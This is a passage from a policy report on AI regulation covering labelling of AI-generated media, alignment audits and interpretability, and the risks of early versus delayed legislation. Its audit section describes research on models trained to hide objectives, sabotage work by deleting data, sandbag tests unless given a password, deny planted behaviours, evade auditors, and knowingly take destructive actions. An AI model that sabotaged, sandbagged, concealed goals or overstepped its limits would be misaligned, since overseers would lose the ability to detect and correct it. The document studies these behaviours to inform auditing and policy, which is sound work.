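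### How often labels reach the viewer

Marks help the public only if platforms read them. In October 2025 the publication Indicator published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled 169. It repeated the test in March 2026 for *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. In the broadest test, described in *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) posted files from ten popular AI tools on four platforms in September and checked them 24 hours later.

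| Test | Material | Labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 169 (33%) |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos, posted on five platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third, Instagram 15 of 105 images |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 17 files, 59 uploads | 36 (61%): Instagram 14 of 17, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17, YouTube 5 of 8 |

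Instagram went from the worst result in March to the best in September. The different mix of files may explain part of the gain, but the improvement fits Rijsbosch and colleagues' finding elsewhere that platforms now apply more labels themselves and rely less on users to declare AI content. The missing labels are harder to excuse, since free tools could detect signals in 15 of the 17 files. Platforms are also inconsistent. In March, according to IPTC, YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models, but in September it missed the one OpenAI video the researchers posted there.

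Rijsbosch and colleagues also downloaded their own posts to see which marks survived. The platforms had removed most of the original metadata, and only TikTok consistently added signed metadata recording its own label. The signals that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools look for mostly survived. This suggests that watermarks withstand ordinary processing better than the Assembly committee feared, but it doesn't show that they would withstand deliberate attempts to remove them. The Washington Post had an even worse result when it posted a video from OpenAI's Sora on eight platforms, according to a copy of its report in the AI Incident Database. None of the platforms kept the Content Credentials, and only YouTube gave any sign that the video was AI-made.

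These tests used files whose makers had not tried to hide anything. To see whether deceptive content gets labelled, Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 public posts and had experts examine 500 of them. Among the 400 found with search terms such as "war", "flood" and "trump", the experts identified 43 deepfakes, realistic fakes that a viewer could take for genuine. Only 14 of the 43 had a label from the platform or its labelling tool. With so few cases, the true labelling rate could be anywhere from about 20 to 48 percent. It could well be at the lower end, because the experts counted only fakes with clear visual signs and may have missed the best ones. The deepfakes in the sample had a median of 160,000 views.

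### The laws in China, Europe and California

China's Measures for the Identification of AI-Generated and Synthetic Content, which took effect on September 1, 2025, go furthest in what they require of platforms. AI generation services must put a hidden label in the metadata, and a visible one on content that could confuse the public. Platforms must check uploads and mark them as AI-generated if the metadata shows it, possibly AI-generated if the user declares it, or suspected if the platform detects traces of AI generation. A user can get a file without the visible label by accepting responsibility for labelling it, and the service must keep a log for at least six months.

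| | China | EU AI Act, Article 50 | California AI Transparency Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden mark by the generator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Visible label | On content that could mislead | On deepfakes, and on some text about matters of public interest | No longer required |
| Text | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Duties on platforms | Check uploads and label them | None in the AI Act; a separate law expects large platforms to consider labels | Detect, show and keep provenance data from January 1, 2027 |
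| Start | September 1, 2025 | August 2, 2026; December 2, 2026 for systems already on the market | August 2, 2026 |

The EU AI Act requires companies that provide generators to mark their output in a machine-readable form. Those who use the generators must disclose deepfakes, but the Act exempts people acting in a purely personal capacity, who post a large share of what appears on social media. The maximum fine is the same as for providers of general-purpose models, according to FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation.

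A voluntary code of practice adds detail. The Commission published the final version on June 10, 2026 (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*), less than eight weeks before the duties began. According to European Commission guidance, companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply, while others must convince national authorities that their own methods are adequate. By November 18 the code had 266 signatories, 103 of them for the section on generators (European Commission (2026)). Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed that section. xAI and Midjourney, whose image generators are also widely used, had not, though the law still applies to them.

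California's legislature postponed its AI transparency act once and rewrote it soon after it took effect. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) describes the delay from January 1 to August 2, 2026. The original version covered generators with more than a million monthly users and made them offer a visible label, a hidden mark and a free detection tool, with penalties of $5,000 per violation per day. Governor Newsom signed the rewrite, SB 1000, on September 30, 59 days after the original took effect. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), SB 1000 removes the user threshold and the visible-label option, keeps the hidden mark, and only requires the detection tool to verify a company's own marks.

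The bill's author told the Assembly committee that the 2024 act no longer accurately described the leading technology, and that visible labels lead people to assume that anything unlabelled is authentic. The committee's analysis also records a complaint from Disability Rights California that some people who cannot speak use AI voices, and that a label could present their own words as synthetic and reveal a disability. SB 1000 exempts such tools until 2029.

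A companion law addresses platforms that remove the marks. Under the text in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), large platforms must detect provenance data from January 1, 2027, show users what it contains, and not knowingly remove it where keeping it is technically feasible. The duty covers only data that follows widely adopted standards, so a company's private watermark might not count. Camera makers must offer provenance marking from 2028, which would help people show that a picture is real.

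Early compliance was poor. In August, Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reported a survey of 13 companies by Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS. Seven had no dedicated public detector, apparently in breach of their obligations, and only one of the other six had a tool that recognized every image from its own generator. The survey was done within days of the start date, so compliance has probably improved. None of these audits covers platforms inside China, so China's mandate, the longest-running, has the least independent evidence.

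### The incidents that labels could help with

Labels matter when the harm depends on people believing that something is real. In 2023 a fake recording of a Slovak candidate boasting about rigging the election spread days before the vote. If the makers had used a mainstream voice tool that marks its output, and the platforms had detected the mark, listeners could have seen a warning. But in some of the user studies that Rijsbosch and colleagues review, labels didn't cancel the effect of a fake and could make unlabelled fakes more believable.

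Labels would help less against other harmful uses of AI-generated content. Scammers in Hong Kong took $25.6 million from a company by impersonating its executives on a video call, with no platform in between to check for a label. Sexual deepfakes of schoolchildren cause harm even when everyone knows they are fake, so victims need removal and prosecution more than a label.

Labels do not make a dangerous model safer. Attack code works just as well with a watermark in it, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were not trying to pass off AI-generated images as real. The false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police comes closest to a labelling problem, but watermarks are weakest in short text, and the police website would have needed a detector to find one.

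### Ready for companies that cooperate

| Test | Marking and labelling by cooperative companies | Identifying content from people who avoid labels |
|---|---|---|
| Written specification | Pass: three sets of legal rules and an industry standard exist | Fail: no method is reliable enough to specify |
| Outside checking | Pass: an inspector can post a marked file and look for the label | Fail: nobody knows the true origin of most posts |
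| People to check | Pass: a few researchers tested four platforms | Weak: experts need time for each post and often disagree |
| Evidence | Mixed: labels reach many viewers, with uncertain effects on belief | Weak: some detectors call real photographs fake |
| Legal authority | Pass in China, the EU and California | Contested: courts have blocked two Californian laws on election deepfakes |
| Compliance within months | Pass for generators, partial for platforms | Fail |
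| Cheap, reversible mistakes | Mostly pass: California fixed its act within two months | Fail: false accusations discredit real evidence |

Governments can require cooperative companies to label AI-generated content now. A law written in the weeks after an incident should require generators to use both signed metadata and a watermark, because metadata carries more information and watermarks survive more copying and editing. It should also forbid platforms from removing either one, and have an inspector post known labelled files every month and publish a score for how well each platform preserves the labels. Government agencies could also sign their own emergency footage without waiting for a new law.

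No government can yet enforce a rule that platforms identify every fake. China's "suspected" category shows how a law can use uncertain detection, by requiring the label to state the uncertainty. According to Rijsbosch and colleagues, YouTube has taken a similar approach since May, letting creators remove labels applied by its internal detector but not those based on more reliable signals. Few platforms offer anything comparable. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platform policies, found only two, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let people appeal when the platform mislabels human work as AI-generated. A legislature that wants platforms to act on uncertain detection should require them to offer this appeal and to decide it quickly enough to help someone whose real photograph of a disaster has been labeled as AI.

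## Interpretability and alignment audits

If an AI agent caused a disaster by doing something its developer never intended, legislators would want to know whether the model had unnoticed goals or habits, and whether the company's other models shared them. An alignment audit looks for such problems in the model itself, whereas labels and detectors deal with what a model produces, and an outside audit of the kind Illinois requires compares a company's conduct with written rules. Some auditors only talk to the model, while others use interpretability, a set of methods for working out from a model's internal computations what it represents and why it acts as it does.

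Interpretability would appeal to legislators because an inspector who could identify a model's intentions directly would not have to rely on its answers. Developers already run alignment audits before they release models, but nobody knows how often these audits miss a problem, which makes it hard to require a model to pass one.

### What an alignment auditor does

As a language model processes text, it turns each word-piece into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them from one layer to the next. Anyone who runs the model from its weights can record these numbers.

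A probe is a simple classifier that detects one property from a model's activations. To detect deception, for example, the auditor records the activations while the model gives honest and deceptive answers, then finds the weighted sum of the activations that best separates the two groups. On new text, a high sum suggests deception. A probe needs little computing power, but the auditor must have the model's weights or get the developer to run the model. Most of the staff time goes into collecting examples and checking that the probe responds to deception rather than a quirk of style.

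Probes find only what the auditor thought to look for. For a more open search, auditors use a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the activations into "features" that a person can read. At each word-piece it approximates the list of numbers, a, as a sum:

a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern, or feature, that the autoencoder learned in training, and each f is the strength of that feature at this point in the text. Nearly all the strengths are zero, so a few features account for each word-piece. Auditors work out what a feature means by reading the passages where it is strongest. For each new model, someone must train an autoencoder on the model's activations, which requires access to the weights and considerable computing power, and then sort through thousands of features. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes a less demanding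 method that fits a new model to an existing set of features using a few hundred transcripts.

A feature can accompany a behaviour without causing it, so auditors test for causes by changing the model's activations and observing its behaviour. In one common method, called steering, they take the difference between the activations for two contrasting prompts and add it to the model's activations as it writes. Auditors therefore need access that lets them alter the running model, which ordinary customers lack, and staff who can compare many answers from the altered and unaltered model.

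Automated agents question the model at scale without access to its internals. Each agent is a language model that invents situations, plays the user and scores the replies. It may write the first words of a reply and let the model continue, or have the model write the user's next message, which can bring out things the model learned to withhold as an assistant. Public products often don't allow these techniques, so an outside auditor may need special settings from the developer. The main use of staff time is reading the most suspicious transcripts.

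### Blind tests with a planted problem

Auditors can't check their conclusions about a real model, because nobody knows for certain what hidden problems it has. Researchers therefore plant a problem in a model and ask auditors to find it, without telling them what it is.

Anthropic's researchers ran the best-known test of this kind in March 2025. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), they trained a model to exploit known biases in a reward model, the system that scores answers during training, and to keep this objective secret. Teams then investigated the trained model with behavioural tests, interpretability tools and searches of the training data. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. The team that failed had no access to the training data, and the others relied heavily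 on samples of it.

One failure among four teams is weak evidence that data access determined which teams succeeded, but a later experiment supports that explanation. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, AI agents attempted the same puzzle, and interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were key to solving it. A single agent succeeded 13 percent of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42 percent. Anthropic had developed the agents partly on this puzzle, so they might do worse on a new one.

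In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the audit that Anthropic runs before a release. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who does the same job for real releases then had two hours to judge the five models, and judged them all correctly.

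The agent's summaries and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Individual transcripts contained clear evidence against the other two, but averaging hid it, so a fully automated audit, if the law allowed one, would have missed them. The test was also fairly easy, since the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did. It was small too, and a procedure that missed 63 percent of saboteurs would still catch all three about one time in 20.

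Auditors did much worse against models designed to fool them. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team at the UK AI Security Institute built five models. Two of them underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless, but the team gave them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors. The auditing team spent up to 160 person-hours on transcripts, prompts and probes and judged one model correctly. It missed one of the two sandbagging models and flagged all three harmless ones. With up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it judged two of the five correctly, still worse than guessing. Taylor and colleagues warn that five models are too few to give a reliable detection rate.

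The same experiment produced a method that regulators could use. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full ability every time. The training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too, so it can't show which models were holding back, but this matters little to a tester who only wants to know what a model can do. A law could require this step before a dangerous-capability test, although a model that underperforms on its own initiative might resist it better than one trained to underperform unless given a password. For the most dangerous tasks, writing even one correct answer could be hazardous.

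### How much it helps to look inside

Sheshadri and colleagues made the broadest comparison of tools. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them to deny the behaviour when asked. An AI agent investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses at the behaviour per investigation.

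| Extra tool, besides ordinary chat | Looks inside the model? | Behaviour found |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Many machine-written openings of raw text for the model to continue | No | 58.0% |
| Many prompts asking the model to write the user's messages | No | 53.2% |
| Many replies with the first words already written | No | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, an automated auditing tool | No | 30.9% |
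| Steering the model towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools relied on prompting alone. Steering towards honesty made the agent perform worse because the steered models often confessed to problems they didn't have. Tools that examine a model's internals helped with some targets. Sparse autoencoders showed features related to AI regulation in a model trained to be sceptical of it, and raised the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. But with two of the prompting tools, the agent found the same behaviour in 15 of 16 runs.

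Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models trained on documents describing the behaviour were the easiest to audit. The hardest were trained on example conversations and then given the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. On those, the agent found the behaviour 22 percent of the time on average, and no tool raised that rate by more than about two percentage points. A regulator would not know which group a real model resembled.

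The agent also failed to use good evidence. In two thirds of the runs that offered the simple raw-text tool, the agent never used it. In one case, the features pointed to programming-contest problems, but the agent did not work out that the model was cheating by writing the expected test answers into its code. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so today's strongest models would probably do better with the same tools.

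Some newer methods have done better, though they still miss many behaviours. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) tested an add-on that trains a model to report behaviours it has learned. This method found 59 percent of the behaviours in the same benchmark, compared with 53 percent for the next-best method and 44 percent for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals.

The benchmark also has faults. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of the benchmark's smaller models, built on Alibaba's Qwen, against criteria fixed in advance. Only seven clearly showed the behaviour they were supposed to have, and the paper's new method worked on all seven. Some misses on the smaller models may therefore have happened because there was little to find. The larger Llama models used for the main results passed a looser check, since all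 of them showed their behaviour more strongly than the original model did.

Planted problems may also be easier to find than real ones. A narrow round of extra training leaves fairly clear traces, while a problem that arose gradually in ordinary training could be harder to detect. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) concludes that it is unclear whether gains on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones.

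### How developers use the results

OpenAI requires its newest models to undergo an alignment evaluation before they are used inside the company. It describes the evaluation of GPT-6 Astra as "blocking", and Lehane calls it a mandatory gate, though OpenAI imposed the requirement on itself. Since the July break-in began with an internal test, requiring the evaluation before internal use makes more sense than requiring it at public release.

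A release gate can only stop problems that the evaluation detects. OpenAI's system card for Astra reports that the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that signs of it recognising tests limit what the alignment results show. Transformer quotes the company's admission that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it." One of OpenAI's own monitoring researchers said publicly that he was very worried it was already doing so on safety tasks. OpenAI released the model anyway, and reported that it behaved better than earlier models on many alignment tests. A legal duty to run the evaluation would have changed nothing in this case, but the public would know much less if OpenAI had not disclosed the weakness.

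One of the alignment assessments in Anthropic's system cards shows what interpretability can add. Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal, and Anthropic concluded from the model's internal signals that it was aware these actions were transgressive while it took them. Its behaviour alone would have looked much the same if it had made a mistake, which a developer would correct differently.

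Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that runs through all its behaviour and is unknown to the company. The alignment assessment is one of four supports for that claim. The others concern experience with earlier models and Anthropic's training methods. The report also concedes that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. In September, after incident disclosures, Anthropic raised its estimate of alignment risk from "very low" to "low" in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1. A regulator who had certified the company's models on the August argument would have had to reconsider within weeks because of events outside the audit.

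### What a compulsory pass would need

A pass mark requires scores that mean the same thing in every audit. Treutlein and colleagues say their scores can be used to compare models but have no absolute meaning, because they depend on the mix of prompts the auditing agent wrote. Even their harmless models misbehaved more than the versions Anthropic sells, and one gave a false report while acting as a monitor. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) adds that an automated auditor's results can depend on the background information it receives. Two companies could therefore run the same software on similar models and get different results.

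Officials would also need to know how often an audit misses a problem. Showing with 95 percent confidence that an audit misses fewer than 5 percent of problems would require it to catch 59 different planted problems in a row. *AuditBench* has 56 models but only 14 behaviours, and its best tools miss around two in five. Officials would need the false-alarm rate as well, since an audit like the British team's would have blocked every harmless model it examined.

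Problems that nobody has described beforehand are the hardest to find. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) studies tools that describe a model's activations in ordinary language. It cites earlier research which found that half of these tools' free-form answers are too generic to check. Without labelled examples, its best confidence measures ranked a correct answer above a wrong one only about two times in three on the weakest tool, compared with one in two by chance. This ranking helps an investigator decide what to read first, but it would be poor grounds for banning a product.

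Most interpretability tools, such as probes and autoencoders trained on a model's activations, must be refitted for each new model. The reference-atlas method reduces that work, and in a controlled test its features directly matched the planted objectives, including promoting an invented dessert brand. But the researchers ranked those features by comparing transcripts that showed each objective with transcripts that did not, and a real auditor would not have such transcripts. If a statute named a particular tool, a developer could make the rule meaningless by changing its model's design.

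Researchers often explain a model's behaviour by pointing to a small group of its components. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) warns that such explanations can mislead when basic validity checks are missing, and proposes a checklist. Regulators would need a similar checklist before they could accept these explanations as proof. They would also need more people qualified to judge them than the small pool that outside audits already draw on.

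An agency would probably find it harder still to judge whether a developer's alignment research as a whole is good. Anthropic calls measuring the success of such research "enormously challenging", although benchmarks and tools such as Petri now measure common model failures like deception and sycophancy. Competent inspectors could agree on those scores and still disagree about whether a company's research is adequate.

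### Writing a training method into law

A legislature could try to prevent misalignment, rather than test for it, by requiring every developer to use a particular alignment training method, meaning a way of training a model to behave as its developer intends. Such a rule has some appeal because inspectors could check whether a company had used the method without judging whether the model was safe, and companies could no longer cut corners to save money.

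The evidence for making any one method mandatory is poor. In Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, AI agents searched for better ways to train strong models using weaker ones as teachers. Their best idea worked in small-scale experiments but gave no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. A legislature acting on the small-scale result would have required a method with no demonstrated benefit for a commercial model.

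Methods are also changing quickly. In August 2026, Anthropic described agents that devised training methods to address failures such as deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers, though on small open models. If a statute passed in July had required a specific method, it would have named an older one, and amending it could take a year. Lehane similarly writes about state safety laws that harmonization "does not mean freezing requirements in place."

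A required training method could even make audits harder. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their models extra training against confessing, and the models kept misbehaving but admitted it far less often. If the legal standard for a training method were how rarely models admit to bad goals, this method would score well.

In the train-control mandate, Congress defined what the system had to do without naming a technology. A legislature can't do the same for alignment, or set a pass mark, until it can measure whether a model is aligned. A more practical law could forbid developers to train a model on the questions that auditors will use. Inspectors could check compliance by searching the training data for those questions.

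### Access and disclosure

What a legislature could require now is access for qualified researchers and publication of what developers did and found. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products, and that when assessors do see more, developers can influence the timing, the scope and what gets published. The blind tests suggest what the law should open up:

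- the settings that let an auditor write the start of a reply or have the model continue raw text, which the best tools in *AuditBench* needed;
- a way to search the training data, which the failing team in March 2025 lacked;
- the ability to record and change activations.

Researchers could do all of this on the developer's computers without taking a copy of the weights. Some confidential data would still need protection, and Reuel and colleagues list third-party access to models as an open technical problem. A first rule could therefore give a few vetted researchers per company access and guarantee their right to publish after a short security review.

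Developers should disclose which tools they used, how many hours people spent reading transcripts, which problems they found and decided not to fix, and which problems their methods probably can't detect. OpenAI's admission about sandbagging is a good model for the last item. Developers should also have to test the audit. Anthropic has shown that a company can plant sabotaging models among harmless ones and see whether its own auditors can tell them apart. An outside group should choose the planted problems, because a company that chose its own could pick easy ones. The developer would publish the misses and the false alarms.

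| Test of readiness | Access and disclosure | Passing an alignment audit | A prescribed training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written specification | Partial: a law can list the tools, data and results | Fail: no score has a fixed meaning | Partial: a law could describe a method, but it would soon be out of date |
| Outside checking | Pass: researchers know whether they got access | Fail: nobody can confirm that a model is clean | Partial: inspectors would need training records |
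| People to check | Partial: enough for a few companies | Weak | Weak |
| Evidence | Indirect: access helped in some blind tests | Weak: many misses and, in one test, only false alarms on harmless models | Weak: a promising method gave no clear gain at full scale |
| Legal authority | Pass in the EU for access to models; missing in US federal law | Missing in the United States | Missing in the United States |
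| Compliance within months | Pass for disclosure, partial for access to activations | Unclear | Doubtful: developers might have to retrain models |
| Cheap, reversible mistakes | Mostly pass, apart from leaks | Fail: it could clear a dangerous model or block a safe one | Fail: every developer could end up with the same flaw |

Disclosure requirements are ready now, because the largest developers already publish much of this material. Access to models' internals is partly ready and could be working at a few companies within a year. Requirements to pass an audit or use a particular training method are not ready. Both depend on a reliable way to measure alignment, which researchers have not yet found, so more money or staff would not make them ready by a fixed date.

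## Acting too early or having nothing to require

If a legislature required every frontier model to pass an alignment audit this winter, two competent inspectors could apply the rule in opposite ways. If it rejected the idea and did nothing else, the public might lose interest within a year, leaving no AI law able to pass. People who argue about AI regulation tend to fear one of these errors far more than the other. The harm from either depends partly on drafting, because a mandate that officials can correct within a few years is much less risky than one they can't.

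### The argument over Sarbanes-Oxley

Legal scholars have debated the same choice since Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, seven months after Enron filed for bankruptcy and a month after the telephone company WorldCom admitted a huge accounting fraud. The Act restricted what auditors could sell to their clients, required independent audit committees, banned most company loans to executives, and made chief executives certify the accounts.

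Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, attacked these provisions as "quack corporate governance" in the title of a 2005 article. She reviewed the studies available in 2002 and found little reason to expect the provisions to improve companies' accounts or performance. Most studies had found, for example, that auditors who sold other services to a client did not do worse audits. Reformers had promoted these ideas for years, and in her account Congress took them up because they were at hand when it needed to pass something. Kingdon described the same process, but Romano warns that a proposal can be ready for a crisis without anyone having shown that it works. She later recommended automatic review of financial laws passed in a crisis, and letting regulators grant exemptions so that companies can try alternatives.

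John Coffee, of Columbia Law School, made the opposing case in 2012, after the financial crisis had led to another large reform, the Dodd-Frank Act. He doubted that Congress would ever get a calm period in which it could pass a better law. He argued that banks have far more at stake than any one of the millions of investors, so banks lobby constantly while investors rarely organize, and only a crash gives reformers the votes. Once the public stops paying attention, the industry lobbies the agencies that enforce the law, and enforcement weakens. Coffee called this rise and fall a "regulatory sine curve". On his account, a law with an expiry date would come up for renewal just when the industry had recovered its influence.

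The Securities and Exchange Commission expected its rule on internal financial controls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to cost the average company about $91,000 a year, but large companies surveyed by an association of finance executives reported first-year costs of more than $4 million. Small companies faced the highest costs for their size, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted the smallest from the audit of those controls. John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan later reviewed more than 120 studies of the Act's first ten years. They found that costs had fallen over time, partly because regulators had room to change how they applied the hastily written law. Financial reporting seemed to have improved, though the research could not establish how much of the improvement was due to the Act.

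### What a premature mandate costs

The most serious danger is false assurance. American regulators once wrote the ratings of a few credit-rating agencies into their rules on how much capital financial firms had to hold. The agencies then gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that collapsed in the 2008 crisis. Investors and officials had relied on the ratings when they should have examined the securities, and in 2010 Congress told regulators to take ratings out of their rules. A compulsory alignment audit could have a similar effect. If an audit missed a problem, and a hospital, an insurer or the developer's own security team relaxed its precautions because the model had passed, the audit would do more harm than no audit.

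Mandates also redirect research. Suppose a 2025 statute had required auditors to examine models with sparse autoencoders. Companies would have hired people to train an autoencoder for every model, and *AuditBench* would still have found the following year that simple prompting tools caught more hidden behaviours on average than autoencoders did. Researchers with a better method would have had to persuade legislators as well as colleagues. Redirecting research can help a field that is short of money, which is the best argument for Illinois's audit requirement, but it does harm when nobody yet knows which method to fund.

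Compliance costs tend to be fixed, so they favour large companies. For example, a hypothetical compliance team costing $20 million a year would take 4 percent of the revenue of a company earning $500 million, but 0.02 percent of the revenue of one earning $100 billion. The leading developers also wrote many of the practices that legislators copy, so they have already done most of the work. The state laws partly address this by putting their heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Lehane wants federal rules to apply only to the "handful" of laboratories at the frontier, and the sponsors of a House bill, in Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, promise to spare smaller firms "unnecessary federal red tape".

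NetChoice, a technology trade group, objected to the June discussion draft in Congress on different grounds. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, its policy director warned that the audits and data-sharing rules "could risk entrepreneurs' trade secrets and private records". Few of the frontier developers that the audits would have covered are usually described as entrepreneurs, but the concern about secrets is reasonable for any company that has to open its systems to a private auditor that may later work for a competitor.

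Rules can also stay in force after the technology they require is outdated. Sealed-beam headlamps, a design from around 1940, were a good choice when they became mandatory in the United States, but regulators didn't allow replaceable bulbs until 1983, long after European drivers had them. AI methods become outdated much faster. METR's hardest software tasks, for example, were already too easy to set an upper limit on the abilities of one of this summer's models.

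These costs lead some critics to prefer a pause on regulation while everyone learns. Dean Ball's draft statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), combined transparency duties for developers with reliance on the common law, the judge-made rules under which people sue for harm. It also included a three-year national "learning period" to prevent a patchwork of "precautionary" state rules. The proposal shares some ground with the case for regulation, since it would make developers disclose what they do. Its weakness is the fixed length of the pause. Three years from 2025 would have lasted until 2028, through the Hugging Face break-in and any worse event that follows it, and states would have had to wait regardless of what anyone had learned.

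### What waiting costs

By mid-September, eight weeks after OpenAI's announcement, the window for Congress to legislate before the midterms was "essentially shut", according to *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) counted 11 bills that House committees had approved but the full House had not taken up. In the Senate, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that senators did not expect Kennedy's forthcoming shutdown bill, Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence or Josh Hawley's safety bill to advance.

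Delay did improve the proposed legislation that autumn, and by early December members of Congress had published stronger bills than any they had offered in July. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from passing new laws on frontier transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to the LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*. The revised version leaves stronger state laws alone. If Congress had passed the July text, the country would have a federal law today, but states would have less freedom to improve on it. Congress still has not passed a law, however, and the next event that focuses attention on AI may kill people.

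When no suitable law exists, officials still act, but the steps they take are often worse. The June export order was blunt, and the October statement on incident reporting was largely symbolic. Neither would have been the obvious choice if Congress had already passed a law that defined an incident and granted graded powers.

The International AI Safety Report, which a large international group of experts writes for governments, calls the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act before the evidence is strong may impose measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but waiting for strong evidence may leave them unprepared when a serious risk arrives. The report leaves the choice to policymakers.

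Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell propose a partial solution in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They value evidence, but argue that a very high standard of proof makes governments neglect the risks that are hardest to study. They also point out that tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil-fuel companies in the 1980s used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They suggest beginning with "evidence-seeking" policies, and list 15 goals for them. It is sensible to require less prior evidence for a duty to report incidents than for a duty to use a particular training method, because the reports supply evidence whether or not they reveal a serious problem.

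Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, an essay from the think tank LawAI, extend this from information to government powers. They assume that AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution may arrive within about ten years and that its benefits will probably outweigh its risks. They reject leaving safety to the market, because companies under competitive pressure underinvest in it. They also reject strict precautionary rules, which they think give little guidance on what to regulate when the risks are uncertain. They want governments to "prepare to regulate" by collecting information, protecting whistleblowers, writing definitions that officials can update, and building the capacity to test models. They expect the cost to fall mainly on taxpayers, with a negligible burden on companies.

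That estimate is too low for mandatory government testing before deployment, which is part of their own programme, because even a short test can delay a release. How well flexible powers work also depends on the officials who hold them, and the June order used one of the most flexible powers the Commerce Department had. The essay's strongest point is that an agency needs years to hire and train people, so it has to start before anyone can be sure it will need them. Events have since strengthened that argument.

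OpenAI went further in September, when Lehane called for "meaningful action over policy perfection" and wanted Congress to pass mandatory, capability-based safety rules before it adjourned. He also supported shared standards for when developers should slow or stop. He wrote that OpenAI had changed its mind about some California bills after a recent jump in AI capabilities. This is a reason to make laws easy to revise, because a company close to the technology had misjudged the need for those bills shortly before.

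In a coalition letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, also asked the Senate to act, but set a higher minimum for any federal law. They want the government, not the companies, to write binding safety standards, independent audits to be compulsory, and states to remain free to go beyond the federal rules. They would presumably oppose some of the compromises that Lehane would accept.

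They have good reason to be cautious, because a weak law can close the policy window as effectively as no law. Charlie Bullock, who co-wrote *Radical Optionality*, considered the Great American AI Act the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but in *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) he judged it a net loss as written because it would have overridden so many state laws. In October, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) made a similar criticism of a leaked draft that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. Hashim argued that the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, would arguably make it harder to stop a dangerous release than under existing law, and could "slam" the policy window shut. Congress seldom returns to a subject soon after passing a major law on it, so the first statute needs a way to expand its requirements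 later.

### An invented example

This example uses invented numbers and doesn't describe a real safety measure. Suppose legislators are considering a method that has a 0.3 chance of working. If it works, it prevents 10 units of harm a year. If it doesn't, it causes 4 units of harm a year through wasted effort and misplaced trust. The example covers ten years, and everyone will know whether the method works by the end of year three.

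A fixed mandate, which stays in force whatever happens, has an expected value of

10 × (0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 4) = 2.0

Legislators could instead wait three years for proof. They would then require the method only if it worked, for the remaining seven years. But by then the public may have lost interest, so suppose there is only a 0.25 chance that the law still passes:

0.3 × 0.25 × 7 × 10 = 5.25

Waiting beats the fixed mandate even with those poor odds, which is Romano's side of the argument in miniature. Now suppose legislators pass the mandate at once and officials drop it after three years if it has failed:

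0.3 × 10 × 10 − 0.7 × 4 × 3 = 21.6
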